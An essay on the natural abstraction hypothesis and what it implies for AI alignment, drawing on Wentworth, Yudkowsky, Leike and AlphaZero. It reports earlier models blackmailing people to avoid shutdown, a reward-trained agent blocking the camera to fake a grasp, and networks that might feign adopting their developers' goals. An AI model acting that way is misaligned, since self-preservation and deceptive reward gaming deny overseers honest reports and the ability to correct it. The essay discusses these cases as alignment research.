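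P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

The top line means that someone who knows Λ can learn nothing more about either part from the other. The bottom line means that either part alone is enough to work out Λ. The temperature of a gas very nearly meets both conditions. It can be worked out from a small region anywhere in the container, and someone who knows it learns nothing about the molecules in one region by studying those in a distant one.

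Both parts reveal Λ, and Bob's concept covers everything they have in common, so it must contain Λ. Conversely, Bob might use the whole of X₁ or the whole of X₂ as his concept, so Alice has no guarantee unless both reveal Λ.

Approximate versions hold too. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. One observer thinks only about which side came up more often in the first batch, and another thinks about the coin's exact bias. The same side nearly always wins both batches, and knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side won the first. It follows that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits, so the second observer's concept almost determines the first's.

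Concepts that meet the conditions don't always exist, as Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge. The theorem also guarantees only that a translation exists, not that it is short or that anyone can find it inside a network. It assumes that both minds make the same predictions, but AlphaZero and a grandmaster often expect different results from the same position. The theorem doesn't cover concepts that depend on such differences.

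### What AlphaZero adds

In the forum post *ASoT Natural Abstractions and AlphaZero*, Mini counts AlphaZero's chess concepts as evidence for the natural abstractions hypothesis. If Mini is right, the contrast between game-trained agents and language models matters less than Leike thought. A self-play agent in a world that contained people would have to predict them, and might develop legible concepts of them in doing so. Language models would still have an advantage, since training on text ties their concepts to words and so lets people give them instructions, which AlphaZero can't take.

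Comparisons with the brain also show convergence. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2026) compared 630 language and vision models with brain scans of people looking at pictures. Models that performed better had activations that matched the brain activity more closely. The correlation between performance and this match was 0.89 among language models and 0.53 among vision models. But people wrote the text and took most of the photographs that such models learn from, so this result can't separate the natural abstraction hypothesis from the human-data hypothesis the way AlphaZero can.

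### Wentworth and Yudkowsky

Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth tries to trace most of their disagreement to this one hypothesis. If it is badly wrong, Wentworth writes, a 99% chance of doom seems reasonable. Instructions would fail because the system could not represent what they mean. A system that cared about keeping humans around would apply its own notion of "humans", and might replace us with something that fitted that notion and used fewer resources. Interpretability would offer weak correlations that broke down in new situations. If the hypothesis is broadly right, all of these approaches could work, though none is certain to. Wentworth gives Yudkowsky's view of the hypothesis a 10–20% chance of being basically correct.

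Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he expects an AI to share some kinds of human concepts more than others. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expects less overlap in concepts about actions, and the least in what he calls reflective concepts, which depend on how the mind that has them works. "Easy to understand" is an example, because an AI may have nothing that corresponds to effort. He considers both human values and corrigibility (a system's willingness to let people correct it) heavily reflective.

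Mobility and threats concern possible actions, so finding them in AlphaZero is weak evidence against Yudkowsky's expectations about such concepts. But no one has looked for reflective concepts in AlphaZero, and there is little reason to expect chess to produce any that people would recognise.

Yudkowsky also doubts that machine learning can reliably make an AI pursue any chosen goal, even one the AI represents well, and he suspects that this accounts for more of the disagreement. Wentworth answered that he doesn't expect ordinary training to do this either. He hopes other techniques can, such as finding the part of a network that searches for plans and giving it a different target.

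### Having a concept and acting on it

*My path to prosaic alignment and open questions* (2023) describes two separate research problems. The first is to find out how well a language model represents human values, especially in unusual situations. The second is to "bind" an agent to those values so that it acts on them.

Understanding something well doesn't determine how a person or a network will act. A swindler needs an excellent understanding of trust. Maia-2 is a small example among networks. When it imitates a beginner, it blunders in positions where its activations contain enough information to find the best move. Leike, who had moved to Anthropic by then, gives a more worrying example in a footnote to the January 2026 post *Alignment is not solved*, writing that it would be fairly easy to make an evil version of Claude that is just as smart and just as good at acting on its own. Such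 a model would presumably understand people about as well as the ordinary one does.

Human concepts can even make a badly aligned system more dangerous. A network that clearly represents its developers' goal can more easily adopt that goal or pretend to have adopted it. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* therefore concludes that the hypothesis would help developers give a system the right goal but might also raise the risk of deception.

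The best reply is that the gap has proved fairly easy to close in practice, at least in the models of 2025. Many of the earlier models that Leike discusses would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Anthropic added some training data aimed at this kind of misbehaviour, and from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards it fell to almost nothing in the company's tests. Modest amounts of data may have been enough because the model already had the relevant concepts. Anthropic also used readable activations to estimate how much of the improvement came from models treating the situation as a possible test, and concluded that this explained only a minor part. Still, success on behavioural tests doesn't show which concept produces the good behaviour.

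### What people call a tree

A network that acts on a human concept might still go wrong if it has learned how people use the concept rather than what they are trying to track with it. *Some thoughts on human abstractions*, a post on an alignment forum, uses the example of a tree. People judge whether an object is a tree by looking at it, and a good enough fake will fool them. Training a network to predict what people write encourages it to model this judgement, including the mistakes. It does much less to encourage the network to represent what a tree actually is, as people might understand it after years of studying biology.

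The problem becomes serious if we replace "tree" with "good", because a system that aims at whatever people would call good has an incentive to produce things that look good. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe a case in which people rewarded an agent for grasping a ball, and it learned to hold its arm between the ball and the camera. Asking for what is "actually" good doesn't help if the system also interprets those words by predicting what people would accept. Live feedback doesn't help either, because someone who asks a robot to cut down a tree might also approve if it cut the tree down and put up a papier-mâché copy of whatever they wanted to see.

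According to *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth thought it about 70% likely that networks trained to predict would develop a simple representation of human values. But he gave only a 10–20% chance that a second system, trained with access to that representation, would become aligned by default. Multiplying the two gives 7–14%. The post explains that the second system might learn "what humans say about values" instead of the values themselves, because this would fit human feedback better.

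A good reply from a commenter on Wentworth's post is that knowing the right answer to a mathematics problem helps to predict the mistakes students will make. Similarly, a network that predicts how people argue about their values may benefit from representing what they are struggling to express. This argument works best where there is a right answer to approximate. Another commenter doubts that there is one for values, since even one person's wants may not form a coherent whole.

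A more modest reply is that the ordinary human concept of honesty, though fallible, may be good enough for now. It might suffice for an honest and correctable assistant that helps developers build a better successor, as long as they don't push the assistant to maximise anything very hard. *Some thoughts on human abstractions* grants that this is plausible and is pessimistic only about systems far beyond human ability.

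### Why chess may be a poor guide to values

Chess has fixed rules, an undisputed result at the end of each game, and centuries of theory to compare a network with. Moral questions have no comparable result to settle them. In chess, game results settle the value of a rook, but separate runs of AlphaZero disagreed about which of two replies to the Ruy Lopez to choose. Many moral questions may be more like the choice of reply than the value of a rook.

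The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* sorts concepts by how likely an advanced system is to outgrow them. It argues that everyday concepts like "dog" and "chair" will probably last, since there may be no better way to tell which things people call dogs than by the features people use. Physicists keep replacing their theoretical concepts with better ones, and an AI could continue this process. People invent other concepts, including those in chess, for a particular purpose, and these would be useless without it. On this account, AlphaZero shares our chess concepts because we gave it our game, and we should expect unfamiliar concepts when systems work on tasks that people have never thought about.

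It isn't obvious whether human values are natural concepts. One argument against this is that evolution assembled them from a jumble of rules of thumb, which are unlikely to have a short description. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* answers that evolution also produced trees, and networks learn the concept of a tree easily. It also reports Wentworth's rough test for a natural concept, which is whether people can grasp it from a few examples without a definition. Values do reasonably well on this test within one culture and worse between distant ones.

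### Agreement that breaks under pressure

A concept that people and a model seem to share may match only on ordinary inputs. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that minds converge because they face similar pressures, as sharks and dolphins did, and that they may diverge when those pressures change. For example, image classifiers usually label apples as people do, but a change to the picture that people barely notice can make a classifier label an apple as a toaster.

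This divergence isn't inevitable. Researchers made classifiers much harder to fool by training them to give the same answer for an image at several resolutions. The changes that still fooled the classifiers made sense to people. For example, an elephant image altered to be classified as a dinosaur had green skin and spikes. So bringing the network's concepts close to ours took a particular design as well as ordinary photographs. Researchers could see and fix the mismatch for apples, but the post says nobody knows whether a language model's concept of goodness has similar flaws.

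Such flaws matter more the harder a system searches. Suppose a system considers 10,000 plans and its concept of a good plan matches ours on all but ten, which it wrongly rates highest. It would rarely pick one of the ten if it chose at random among the plans it considered acceptable, but it would pick one every time if it always chose the highest-rated plan. A concept that is 99.9% right could be safe in a weak system and disastrous in a strong one. We would also be least likely to notice the mistake in the parts of a network that people cannot read, like much of AlphaZero's later blocks.

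### How long the advantage might last

Optimists and pessimists agree on more than this suggests. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which a researcher wrote for colleagues at Anthropic, describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned". *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) observes that models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. In January 2026, Leike also described alignment as still on "easy mode", because people could read and understand what models produced. Models have become much more capable since then.

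The shift that Leike welcomed in 2022 could also reverse. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* argues that Silver and Sutton's plan for agents that learn mainly from experience would produce something like a sociopath, which cooperates only while that serves its interests and doesn't care whether people live or die. Such an agent might have excellent concepts of people, perhaps even legible ones. Better interpretability could reveal the agent's indifference without making it care about people.

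Leike answers that people don't have to align a superhuman system themselves. They need a model that is about as good as they are at alignment research and that they have reason to trust. They can check its work because it would be working in their own field, and it could then help align its successors. A commenter on his post objects that science corrects itself because different researchers make different mistakes. If thousands of copies of one model did the research, they would all have the same concepts, and probably none of them would notice where those concepts were subtly wrong.
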